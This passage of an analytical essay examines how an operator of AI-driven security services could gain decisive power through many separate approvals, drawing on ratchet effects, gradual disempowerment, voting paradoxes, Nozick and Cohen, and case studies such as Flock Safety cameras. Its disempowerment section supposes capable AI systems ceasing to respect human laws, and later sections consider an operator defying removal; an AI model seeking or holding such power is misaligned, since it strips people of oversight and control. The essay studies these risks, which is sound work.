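- **The court never reverses itself.** Howell and colleagues acknowledge that if it could take back full authority, their conclusion would fail by definition. They think American courts rarely withdraw authority that they have recognized in a president.
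- **A ruling in wartime also binds in peacetime.** If each ruling covered only the circumstances that produced it, nothing would accumulate.
- **Nobody else resists.** The model leaves out legislatures, parties and public opinion.

The telecommunications regulator in the five-service example is in a better position than this court, because it can refuse an application this year and approve a better one next year. But it has the same problem if its only remedy is to revoke the company's whole license, since it will hesitate to do that over one small extension. Earlier approvals can also bind the regulator as a matter of fairness. A company whose competitor already has a permit will ask why it can't have the same one, and a court may ask the regulator to explain the difference.

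Operators can also create the precedent first and seek approval later. Howell and Wolton observe in *The Politician's Province* (2018) that politicians sometimes enter a new policy area without authorization, hoping that the intervention will justify later ones.

### What emergencies leave behind

In the model, a crisis raises authority sharply, but the model simply assumes that authority stays high afterwards. *Government Growth*, by the economic historian Robert Higgs, argues that roughly this happens in practice, through a "ratchet effect" in which governments expand rapidly during wars and depressions, then give up much but not all of the expansion. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Extensions of power survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and people who have lived through years of activist government come to expect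 it.

Higgs gives figures for government spending as a percentage of GDP:

| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |

The first two columns look like a ratchet. Two years after the First World War, spending was far above its prewar level in Britain and the United States but had barely changed in neutral Sweden. Sweden's later growth is a problem for the theory, though. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden avoided both world wars, had a fairly mild depression and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Something other than crises must have caused most of that growth.

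Statistical tests have found a ratchet in government spending, but a weak one. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied rich OECD countries from 1975 to 1998. The ratio of spending to GDP rose in recessions and fell only partway back in expansions, which raised spending by about 2 percent of GDP in the long run. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, studied Swedish and British data going back to the early 19th century and concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of spending growth. They did find an asymmetry in Britain after 1948, but it came from rapid spending increases in good times.

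Higgs replied in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists keep testing a claim about spending, though his theory also covers the scope and power of government. He cites a biographer's observation that wartime service in Washington gave a generation of ambitious Americans a taste for power, along with contacts and beliefs that they took back to their law offices and classrooms, none of which would show up in budget data. His reply is fair, and it matters here because a permission to disconnect computers costs the treasury almost nothing. But it also makes the theory much harder to refute, since there is no agreed measure of power to use instead of spending.

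The F. A. Hayek Program, a research group at George Mason University, points out that in Higgs's account the prevailing ideology determines whether an emergency leads to lasting government expansion. Emergencies can also overlap, so that a second justification is in place before the first expires. Hall and Yonk (2025) describe an extension of the theory to American nuclear weapons, which the government developed out of fear of Nazi Germany and kept building out of fear of the Soviet Union.

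When a security service is followed by a quiet period, it is hard to tell whether the service worked or wasn't needed. Suppose a rogue program spreads through hospital networks, and the telecommunications regulator lets the company disconnect infected machines without notice for six months. If no further outbreak follows, the company can argue that the power works, and its critics can argue that nobody needs it. The critics will be blamed if the power lapses and another outbreak follows, but the company won't be blamed if the power is renewed unnecessarily.

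### Institutions that stop needing people

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case that people can lose power without anyone taking it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. Companies needed workers and customers, while governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and had to keep them at least somewhat content. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, these institutions no longer need people and are under less pressure to look after them. For example, a state has less to fear from its citizens if its revenue comes from taxes on AI companies rather than on wages.

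The paper's second claim is that the losses spread from one system to another. People might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them will use the proceeds to influence the state and public opinion. Friendlier rules then bring those companies more profit. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections and could see what was going on, but a new source of wealth emerged that mostly bypassed them.

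*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop within institutions. An organization that finds human judgment slow and expensive bypasses it where it can. Its staff get less practice, so their judgment gets worse, which makes bypassing them more sensible the next time. In the end, people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer know enough to contest a decision. The paper gives an argument for this but no measurements.

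Critics have mostly disputed that losing jobs would lead to losing control. One objection is that people could own shares in the AI economy, and governments could tax it and pay out the money. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that replies like this shift the burden to another system. People say that the state will regulate the economy, and that culture will hold the state accountable. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture are all coming to rely less on people at the same time, so the system that is supposed to protect the others is under strain too.

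A second objection is that the pressures are real but good advice would overcome them. If every AI system faithfully did what its user wanted, people could ask where a policy was leading and learn that it would make them irrelevant. The paper's defenders reply that most AI systems will work for institutions, which are less aligned with people than they look. The disagreement is about whom the best systems answer to. In the five-service example, they answer to the company, and regulators and the public get the systems' advice secondhand.

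Others doubt that the loss of power would be so bad. Many aristocrats lived comfortably through their decline, and people might do well by trading with far more capable AI systems under laws that protect property. But the aristocrats lived among other humans, who had their own reasons to keep such laws. It is less clear why AI systems that needed nothing from people would keep respecting those laws. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects instead that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted technical progress. A long pause would give people time to notice what they had lost.

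Even *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical review, accepts the paper's point about culture. Until now, cultures that made people unproductive tended to fail, so competition kept cultures within limits that allowed humans to survive. Competition no longer enforces those limits if human work stops mattering.

Nobody has observed an economy that doesn't need people, so the full argument remains a forecast. The narrower claim, that an agency loses the ability to do a task it hands over, describes something much more ordinary but easy to overlook. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that harms which build up through repeated AI use have no single event to draw attention, have several possible causes and are difficult to measure. A cybersecurity agency that loses its best engineers over five years will notice the resignations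 but may blame them on salaries.

### Refusing early and withdrawing late

Suppose that agency has 100 engineers who patch critical software when it approves the company's patching service. Because the engineers then have less to do, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and the agency doesn't replace them. If it later cancels the service, it has to rebuild the team. New engineers learn from experienced ones, so the team can grow by at most half each year. Each year until it is back to 100, nobody writes the patches that the missing engineers would have written.

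| Service canceled after | Engineers left | Years to rebuild | Engineer-years of missing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 5 years | 33 | 2.8 | 109 |
| 10 years | 11 | 5.5 | 330 |

The total shortfall from canceling after five years is about nineteen times that from canceling after one, because the gap is larger and takes longer to close. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the people who leave are the ones who would have trained their replacements. Refusing the service at the outset avoids this shortfall but gives up every benefit the service would have brought, so refusal isn't automatically the cautious choice.

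The agency could keep its engineers as insurance, but over ten years it would pay 1,000 engineer-years of salary to people with little to do, and a budget office would reasonably object every year. Keeping a third of them may be the sensible compromise, because it would cost less and hold the rebuilding time to under three years. Someone has to propose it while the service is new and canceling still looks easy.

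Each of the other services would be hard to withdraw for its own reason. If laboratories and DNA suppliers shut down their own screening because the company does it for them, the health ministry can't restore that screening by canceling the company's contract. New drone crews would take years to train. The permission to disconnect computers looks easiest to withdraw, since the company rarely uses it, but the monitoring service can't stop forbidden training runs without it. In the earlier example, the two together stop 81 percent of those runs, and either one alone stops none.

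This makes approvals harder to withdraw, even when no skills have been lost. When the safety regulator considers ending the monitoring service, it correctly finds that protection would fall by 81 percentage points. The telecommunications regulator finds the same for the disconnection service. Each service appears to be worth everything the pair achieves, so the two estimates add up to 162 points for a pair worth 81. A regulator that measures against the existing package can see how much a new service would add to the operator's power, but when it considers removing a service, it also sees the full loss of protection. If five services all relied on one another, every regulator could truthfully report that its own was indispensable.

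Precedent and crisis both make refusal harder. A regulator can refuse the company's first application with an argument about one service, but to refuse the fifth, it has to explain why a company with a clean record on four others is suddenly untrustworthy. The reason may be that the company already has too much power, even though it has done nothing wrong, but a law about telephone networks rarely allows refusal on that ground. An official who withdraws a service a month before an attack will also have to answer for it, whereas nobody can identify the official whose approval made an operator slightly too powerful.

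### When authority has come back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules and the objectives. On the paper's definition, people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A large package of services may be undesirable long before it reaches that point, and people have regained lost influence a fair number of times in history.

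Government expansions are most often reversed when the need for them goes away. Higgs himself says that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended. Sweden's public spending fell from 60 percent of GDP in 1980 to 54.3 percent in 2006, and Durevall and Henrekson link the decline in the two countries they studied to a smaller share of children and old people, who use the most public services. The need for a security service goes away less easily than the need for a welfare program, because the threat it guards against may never visibly end.

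A body that wants its authority back also has a better chance if it can act without the holder's help. Bolton and Thrower, in *Checks in the Balance*, argue that Congress and state legislatures can restrain presidents and governors only if they have both the formal opportunity and the resources. A legislature with the legal power to cancel the company's permits, but no engineers of its own, would have to ask the company what would happen if it did. New people can matter as much as resources. Howell and colleagues expect courts to reverse their precedents mainly when the judges change. New leadership isn't sufficient, though. Hungary's voters removed a government in 2026, but its election rules stayed in force.

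Some grants of power expire on their own. For several centuries, the Roman Republic dealt with emergencies by appointing a dictator, who could suspend civil liberties but usually held office for only six months. Howell and colleagues discuss this as an exception to their model, because the authority applied to the crisis and lapsed with it. The deadline meant that the Senate did not have to decide during an emergency that the danger had passed. But it worked only if the dictator was willing to leave or the Republic could force him out. Sulla abused the office, and Julius Caesar later forced the Senate to name him dictator for life.

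## Whether consent to each step is consent to the whole

Agreeing to each of several services does not always amount to agreeing to all of them together, even when one small council makes every decision and understands each service perfectly. The company in the five-service example gets its powers from five decisions by five bodies. If its defenders call the result legitimate because the country agreed to each service, they still need to show that it agreed to all five together. The Roman Republic, by contrast, gave a dictator his powers in a single decision, so everyone knew what it had granted.

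### Five voters and three services

Suppose a council of five votes separately on whether to let an operator patch software, monitor computing sites and disconnect flagged computers.

| Voter | Patching | Monitoring | Disconnection | Services the voter supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
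| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |

Each service passes by 3 votes to 2. The council then votes on whether to have all three services or none, and each voter supports the package only if they agree with most of it. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the three services, so the package fails by 3 votes to 2.

This is *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Most voters can be on the losing side of most votes, even though a majority wins each one. Here, voters 4 and 5 win all three votes, while each of the others wins only one. The pattern of votes comes from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), which is about groups that have to answer many yes-or-no questions.

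The council can also reach this outcome one step at a time. Suppose it starts with no services and adds patching, then monitoring, then disconnection. Each new package beats the previous one by 3 to 2, but the final package loses to having no services by 3 to 2. This couldn't happen if the council measured every step on one consistent scale, because improvements on such a scale add up. Majority voting provides no such scale, since a different group of three voters approves each step.

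The paradox can't occur if the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote, but the council's winning sides average only 60 percent. For most voters to lose most of the time, more than half of them must each cast more than half of their votes for the losing side, so over a quarter of all votes must be losing ones. Carl Wagner published this three-quarters rule in 1983, and Baharav and colleagues extended it to voters who consider some questions more important than others.

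There is always some package that doesn't have a majority against it. Anyone who rejects a package would support its opposite, in which every yes becomes a no, so one of the two must have at least as many supporters as opponents. Baharav and colleagues prove that if the voters agree on how important each service is, one of these packages also matches the separate results on more than half of the services, weighted by importance. The council, for instance, could drop any one of its three services, and the remaining two would pass as a package by 4 to 1. But the compromise would be fragile, because the dropped service would still pass 3 to 2 in a later vote of its own.

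When all the services matter equally, a computer can find such a package quickly. Guaranteeing a closer match is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If voters disagree about which services matter, even the basic guarantee no longer holds. Two different views of what is important are enough to create cases in which every package with majority support is arbitrarily far from the separate results. Such disagreement seems likelier for security services, since a hospital patient and a soldier will probably rank software patches and drones differently. A government then couldn't assume that removing one or two services from the approved list would make the rest acceptable as a package.

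The council might set a stricter standard and look for a package that no other package could beat. If the number of voters is odd and they agree on how important each service is, only the result of the separate votes could qualify, because a majority would want to change any package that departed from it. Here that result loses to having no services, so no unbeaten package exists. Baharav and colleagues prove that determining whether there is one is also computationally hard in general. They find this somewhat reassuring, because opponents will struggle to find the package that would defeat the official one. It is less reassuring when the winning package is to approve nothing, which is easy to think of. Five services also make only 32 packages, and a computer could compare them quickly if it knew what the voters thought of each, but in practice nobody asks them.

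### Packages that nobody chose

When the parts of a package are voted on separately, the whole package can win without being any voter's first choice. For example, three voters might each want two of three services: one rejects disconnection, another rejects monitoring, and the third rejects patching. Each service passes by 2 votes to 1, though no voter wanted all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) used the term "the paradox of multiple elections", also the title of their paper, for cases in which the combination that wins through separate votes is the one that the fewest voters chose, or tied for the fewest.

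Brams and colleagues found a real case in California, where voters decided on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, on subjects from child care to term limits. In records of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, they found no voter who had backed the county's winning side on all 28. This is less damning than it sounds, because there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, and the ballots could cover only a small fraction of them. Anyone who skipped a proposition also couldn't match the winning side on all 28, and between 7 and 16 percent of voters skipped any given one. The most common ballot, at 1.75 percent, was blank on all 28.

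Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are more informative, because they allow only eight combinations of yes and no. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6 percent had voted for that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight. 26 percent voted for all three bonds and 25 percent voted for none.

In 1993, the U.S. House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18 percent of members voted for both. No Republican voted for the budget, while three-quarters of Republicans and only 40 percent of Democrats supported the trade agreement. Security services could easily win approval in the same way. People worried about hospitals might carry the vote on patching, and people worried about borders might carry the vote on drones, even if few want one company to do both.

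But a package can be nobody's first choice without most people opposing it. Each of the three voters above agrees with two-thirds of the full package, and all three would take it if the only alternative were no services. In the council of five, by contrast, the full package is the first choice of two members, more than any other package, yet a majority rejects it. When the winning combination receives no votes, Brams and colleagues say only that it is nobody's first choice, not that most voters would prefer something else.

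### When services depend on one another

These examples assume that a voter's opinion of one service doesn't depend on which others the operator already has. That is often untrue of security services. A voter might welcome either monitoring or disconnection alone, but object to one operator having both. If all five council members felt this way, they would unanimously approve either service on its own and unanimously reject the pair. The three-quarters rule wouldn't help here, because it applies only when voters judge each service independently.

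Voting in sequence isn't a reliable remedy, even though everybody knows the result of the first vote before the second. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) shows that it can fail even if all voters know one another's preferences and think ahead. In the paper's example, three residents vote first on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. The first wants both, the second wants only the pool, and the third wants only the court. Two of the three would like a pool whatever happens to the court. But the first resident foresees that if the pool passes, the others will vote down the court to save money, and if the pool fails, the court will pass. She prefers a court alone to a pool alone, so she votes against the pool she wants, and it fails by 2 to 1. A recorded vote therefore isn't always good evidence of what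 the voter was willing to accept.

The outcome can be far worse with more decisions. Five yes-or-no decisions allow 32 packages. A theorem by Xia and colleagues implies that any group of 51 or more voters could have preferences that lead them to a package they all rank among the worst four. Every voter would prefer any of 17 other packages. Changing the order of the votes doesn't fully prevent such results. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often real voters would end up there, and some of the paradoxes disappear if each voter judges every issue independently. Still, they show that publishing the running total isn't enough to make a series of approvals equivalent to a choice of the whole.

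### Nozick's protection agency

Perhaps people don't need to choose the whole. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a state could grow out of a company that sells protection, without violating anybody's rights and without anyone deciding to create it.

He starts with people who have rights but no government. They may defend themselves and punish those who wrong them, but everyone judges their own case, feuds drag on, and the weak can't enforce anything. The story then has four stages:

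1. Neighbors form groups whose members defend one another. Being always on call is a nuisance, so some people go into business selling protection.
2. Clients of different companies quarrel. The companies may fight until one of them takes the loser's customers, divide the territory between them, or agree to obey a common court. Whichever happens, a single system ends up covering almost everyone in an area.
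3. The dominant agency forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods that it considers unreliable. Everyone has the right to resist unreliable punishment, but only this agency is strong enough to exercise the right against all comers, so it has a monopoly in practice. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state, since it protects only those who pay.
4. The ban leaves outsiders unable to defend themselves against the agency's clients, who therefore owe them compensation. The cheapest compensation is protection. Once the agency protects everybody, it is a minimal state.

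Nozick argues that protection becomes a monopoly, unlike most other businesses, because its value depends on how strong other people are. The second-best bakery in town can still sell good bread, but customers of the second-best protector may lose every dispute with customers of the best. Decisive power also depends on how strong others are.

Nobody in Nozick's story sets out to found a state, and he writes that a customer who signs up with the local agency doesn't have in mind "anything so grand." He considers the resulting state legitimate because each stage that led to it was legitimate. *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, a chapter by Cohen, one of Nozick's main critics, opens by quoting the principle: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just."

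Nozick's best-known example starts with wealth distributed in whatever way the reader considers fair. A million fans then each pay the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he finishes the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick asks what could be unjust about the new distribution.

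Nozick does not claim that people consented to the outcome. He sees little point in saying that a state which arose from many separate purchases rests on a social contract, since by that standard a contract would also explain who sits where in a city's movie theaters on a given evening. His account of coercion doesn't rely on consent either. He defines the state's basic coercive power as power that doesn't depend on the consent of the person it is used on, and considers it legitimate only insofar as the state enforces rules that anyone would be permitted to enforce. The company's defenders therefore can't cite him to show that the country agreed to the package, and would have to argue that no agreement was needed.

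That argument is weaker for the company than for Nozick's agency. The agency claims only a right that everybody has, though it alone is strong enough to use it. The company's permit to disconnect other people's computers is a legal privilege that a regulator created and gave to one applicant. The principle about just steps also requires every step to be free of wrongdoing, a condition that the anarchist Murray Rothbard mocked in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. If the company had won even one of its five permits with a false report, the argument would no longer justify the five together.

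Nozick also distinguishes being entitled to wield a power from being entitled to be the one who wields it. A restaurant may serve and bill the people who choose to eat there, but they don't wrong it by eating somewhere else tomorrow. On this reasoning, even though Nozick's theory readily accepts the results of permissible steps, a company with valid permits is entitled to run its services but not to remain the one that runs them.

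### Whether anyone may stop the process

Nozick thinks it would be wrong for a person who sees an agency becoming dominant to forbid others to join it. He argues that a country may strike first at an enemy that is about to attack, but not at a neighbor that is only growing stronger and might attack someday. If the early stages are harmless in themselves and the people involved have good reasons for them, outsiders may not interfere merely because a later wrong would become easier. He accepts that those who hold back may be in a weaker position when the wrong comes.

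This is easier to accept when "weaker" still means strong enough to respond. An operator with decisive power could commit the later wrong when nobody is able to respond, so a rule that permits resistance only then permits it too late. Regulators can also decline to give the company a power over other people's computers that it has never had. Nozick's argument doesn't apply to that option, because declining doesn't forbid anyone from doing what they would otherwise be free to do.

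Nozick describes how everyone could come to regret a state that arose through permissible steps. Two people each decide whether to join a protective agency. If only one joins, that person belongs to the dominant agency and gets 10, while the other has no protection and gets 0. If both join, each gets 5. If neither joins, each gets an amount that Nozick leaves open, trying 7 as an example. With 7, joining is better for each of them whatever the other does, since 10 beats 7 and 5 beats 0, so both join and get 5 when both could have had 7. Other theorists present the state as the solution to dilemmas of this kind, but here it would be the dilemma's "unfortunate outcome."

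Nozick doesn't claim that real people face these numbers, but the example shows that an outcome can be just on his theory, because of how it came about, even though both people would have preferred the alternative. He says that even anarchists who understood the whole process would have trouble avoiding a state, because each person's decision to join barely affects whether a state appears but greatly affects that person's safety. The health ministry in the five-service example is in much the same position when it considers refusing DNA screening in order to limit the company's overall power.

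### Cohen's objection

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that fair exchanges can lead to unfair results because the parties may not foresee the power the exchanges will give someone over others. A fan who pays 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball is thinking about the game, not about what one person could do with a quarter of a million dollars in a society of equals. Cohen's *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* opens with a passage about someone who sells the product of their own work, uses the money to hire a laborer, and ends up with considerably more than they spent. Each exchange seems fair, but the seller now profits from the laborer's work.

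A philosophy blog post, *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), quotes the main steps of Cohen's case. Cohen argued that one reason to limit what anyone may own, however they acquired it, is to stop them from gaining "an unacceptable amount of power over others." Nozick had said that the deal leaves third parties' shares unchanged. Cohen replied that what people can do with their shares depends on what others have, so third parties, including people not yet born, may have an interest in preventing the deal.

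Cohen also argued that fans can pay to see Chamberlain play without wanting him to have the money. They might value equality more than basketball and still buy tickets, because staying home accomplishes nothing unless enough others do the same. He suggested that a democratic decision to tax large fortunes would solve this problem. People could then spend their money as they liked, knowing that the total effect would stay within agreed limits.

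The best reply is that almost every bargain affects somebody in a way the parties didn't predict, and if this were enough to invalidate it, nobody could rely on any bargain. Third parties also often lose out without suffering an injustice, as a restaurant does when a better one opens across the street. People have no general right to have others stay as poor or as weak as they are now. And if the authorities had to preserve a particular distribution, they would have to keep interfering with choices that people make freely. The debate continues, and in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, Rodgers and Rodgers (2017) defend Nozick's argument against a more recent critic, Gordon Barnes, who thinks it neglects practical questions about real-world justice.

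The reply works well for restaurants, and it may work for Chamberlain, who could buy a great deal with his money but couldn't overrule a government. It is weaker when the result is power over everyone else, and an exception Nozick made helps explain why. He held that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, and that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever the thirsty will pay. Even if each purchase of water is innocent, owning all of it is unacceptable because other people can't live without it.

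Whether the ability to resist is like water is debatable. People need some of it to keep any of their other rights, and an operator with decisive power by definition leaves them without enough. Nozick accepts this kind of supremacy in his dominant agency, at least within its territory, but he assumes that those who run the agency will generally do what morality requires, including compensating outsiders, and he admits that they might not. A country deciding whether to approve a fifth service has no reason to make that assumption in advance.

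### Four defects of consent

Cohen's objection combines complaints that have different remedies. Consent to each part of a package can fail to be consent to the whole in at least four ways, and each can occur without the others.

Each of the five bodies knows about its own permit but may not know about the other four. Better records would fix this. It is the least serious defect, because people who learn about all five permits can reconsider, provided they still have the power to act. Knowledge of the total is also a matter of degree, since an official may know that the company has other contracts without understanding what the services can do together.

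People who approved each step may have known what the steps added up to without ever being asked to decide on the whole. This is the council of five's only problem. Its members know exactly which services they have approved, and the package still loses the first time they vote on it as a whole. The many actors in a pivotal process could be in the same position. Information doesn't fix this, because someone still has to ask them about the whole, which is why Brams and colleagues consider letting people vote on combinations directly.

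Some of those affected may have had no say. The foreign laboratory that the company can disconnect had none, and Cohen's unborn third parties can't be asked. A single, fully informed vote on the whole package wouldn't fix this if only the company's customers took part. But requiring everyone's agreement would let one hostile state block every defense against itself. It is more reasonable to require that the approvers consider outsiders' interests and give them some way to object.

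Finally, people may be unable to withdraw their consent. Those who accept a package knowingly, as a whole and with everybody's agreement have consented to it at that time. But a permanent grant also binds them after they change their minds, and it binds successors who never agreed. A grant can become permanent in practice even if no clause forbids withdrawal, as with the cybersecurity agency that lost its engineers.

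The five-service company has all four defects to some extent, and they make one another worse. Bodies that don't know the total have no reason to put it to a vote, and by the time outsiders object, withdrawal may be too difficult.

### Elections and the ability to object

Hardly anyone has voted on the whole body of law they live under. Legislatures build it over generations from thousands of separate acts, and democracies treat the result as binding because citizens can criticize it, challenge it in court and elect people who will change it. If legitimacy required people to choose every outcome as a whole, no government would be legitimate. On this view, the company's package of deployments can be legitimate without a founding vote, provided that people have the same continuing chance to object to it.

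In the 1980 American elections, voters chose a Republican president and Senate and a Democratic House. Brams and colleagues found that only 14 percent of the 315 congressional districts in states with a Senate race that year chose that combination, making it the fourth most popular of the eight possible. The resulting government was still legitimate by ordinary standards, partly because voters could replace the whole House two years later. Some scholars think voters split their tickets on purpose to balance one party against the other. Either way, people could live with the combination and revise it without having to approve it in advance.

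An election can also let people vote on the whole package. If one party promises to keep all three of the council's services and another promises to end them, Voters 1, 2 and 3 can reject all three together. But an election is usually also a vote on schools, taxes and wars, so a government that wins reelection learns very little about what the public thinks of its security contractor. Voters who have never heard how the five permits fit together can't be said to have endorsed the combination by not objecting, and their silence is even weaker evidence of consent if objecting is expensive or dangerous.

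The chance to object therefore addresses the first two defects fairly well, as long as somebody publishes the total and a court, legislature or party can raise the issue. It does less for people abroad, who can't vote the company out. If a foreign court won't hear them, their governments can only negotiate or retaliate.

It fails against the fourth defect because it depends on the holder of power obeying a decision to remove it. This condition weakens gradually. In the earlier 20-step illustration, an operator that defied such a decision would have had about a 39 percent chance of prevailing after five steps and a 92 percent chance after all 20. In both cases, the courts might be open and the elections honest, and the operator might well obey. But after 20 steps, the country would be relying mostly on the operator's willingness to comply, and continued elections would no longer show that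 the public could take back its consent.

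## AI systems already assembled from separate approvals

No company or government today runs AI systems that could prevail against everyone else. But some have built large AI systems through many separate approvals, and the history of those systems shows which of the problems described so far occur in practice.

### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments, police forces and private customers use to watch, identify or classify people.

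| System | Where | Task | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read license plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands (Amsterdam) | Flag possible welfare fraud | Dropped |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Recommend military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
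| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China (Xinjiang) | Combine police and other data on residents | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia (Moscow) | Recognize faces in the metro | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues chose systems that used AI for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information and had enough public documentation in English. They also required the set to span different kinds of political regime. Because they looked only at systems of a kind that can serve repression, their results can't show how often AI projects end up serving it.

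The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that help authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they have done anything. They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both, including safeguards that nobody enforces. The Israeli military said its analysts verify every target that Lavender recommends, but investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was male. American police must log a reason for each search of Flock's data, but the entries are often too vague to audit.

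Sania and colleagues concluded that a system can escape oversight in two ways. If a central authority runs it, as in Moscow and Xinjiang, few people can veto anything. If the system is a loose collection of deployments, like Flock's, responsibility is spread so thinly among the company, the police and other customers that nobody answers for the whole. Flock can't detect when a user abuses the system, and no central body can decide to dismantle it. In the five-service example, many bodies approve one operator, while Flock has thousands of separate users who share one supplier's network, but the gap in oversight is the same.

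The study relied on public sources, most of which Sania and colleagues examined in July and August 2025. Investigators had uncovered more about the technical workings of the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's, so secrecy was not confined to autocracies. Sania and colleagues also left features that counteract abuse for later work, so the study would not show whether a court, a local newspaper or a stubborn city council outweighed a dangerous feature. That omission matters a lot for Flock, because people began to push back in large numbers after most of the research was done.

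### Flock Safety

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that photograph the backs of passing cars and software that reads the plates. According to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*, the software can also recognize a car without its plate, by its paint or by objects in a truck bed. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 communities, and Michigan Public (2026) reports contracts with over 5,000 law enforcement agencies. Common Dreams cites an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 devices, which together make more than 20 billion scans a month.

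Separate local purchases built a national system for tracking cars that nobody voted on. A town council approved cameras for its own roads, a residents' association bought some for its entrance, and a business put one in its parking lot. The private customers own the data they collect, though they get no legal or ethical training and generally face weaker oversight than the police do. Each buyer could judge its own purchase sensibly, but the software also lets users search across places. If every customer shared its data, a nationwide search would cover at least 80,000 cameras, over 2,600 times the 30 that the council of Mountain View, California, had approved.

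Neither the council nor the police chose to share data that widely. In early 2026 the Mountain View police discovered that Flock had switched on a nationwide search setting without telling them, according to recommendations by Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley, 2026). The setting let federal agencies, including the Air Force and the agency that enforces firearms laws, search the city's data, which violated state law and the department's own policy. Flock had also enabled statewide search on 29 of the 30 cameras as soon as it installed them, and neither change needed a new decision from the city.

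Federal agencies also gained access through informal sharing arrangements with local police and private customers, which let them work around state restrictions. Flock had long insisted that it had no federal contracts, but in August 2025 it admitted to running a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused it. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) argued that the pause would do little to protect the public. Local police can also misuse the network's reach. An investigation by the news site 404 Media, which Sania and colleagues cite, found that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

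Berkeley's oversight board also read the city's contract with Flock. If another company buys Flock, it automatically gets Berkeley's data, including years of plate scans and location history. Flock may also forever keep anonymized data derived from Berkeley's data. The board found that the contract gave Berkeley no way to object to either.

A thief in a stolen car can leave town in a few minutes, so cameras are much less useful if the search has to stop at the town line. Police like the cameras because they help solve crimes. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reported that Tempe, Arizona, said the cameras had helped its police even as it ended its contract. The company can also point out that customers own their data and that officers have to give a reason for each search. These are good arguments for having cameras but weaker ones for unlimited sharing,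 because a council would need to know how many of the crimes its police solved with the network could have been solved with local cameras and a few neighbors' data.

Some cities have left Flock, one contract at a time. Evanston, Illinois, made the company remove 19 cameras. Austin, Texas; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Eugene, Oregon, also ended their contracts. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Mountain View's council voted unanimously to end its contract, and that Fitchburg, Wisconsin, left too, while Dunwoody, Georgia, chose to stay. The Los Angeles police dropped the company in July, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026). Many residents feared that local data was helping federal agents find people to deport. TechSpot also lists the cost of the cameras and reports of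 officers misusing them.

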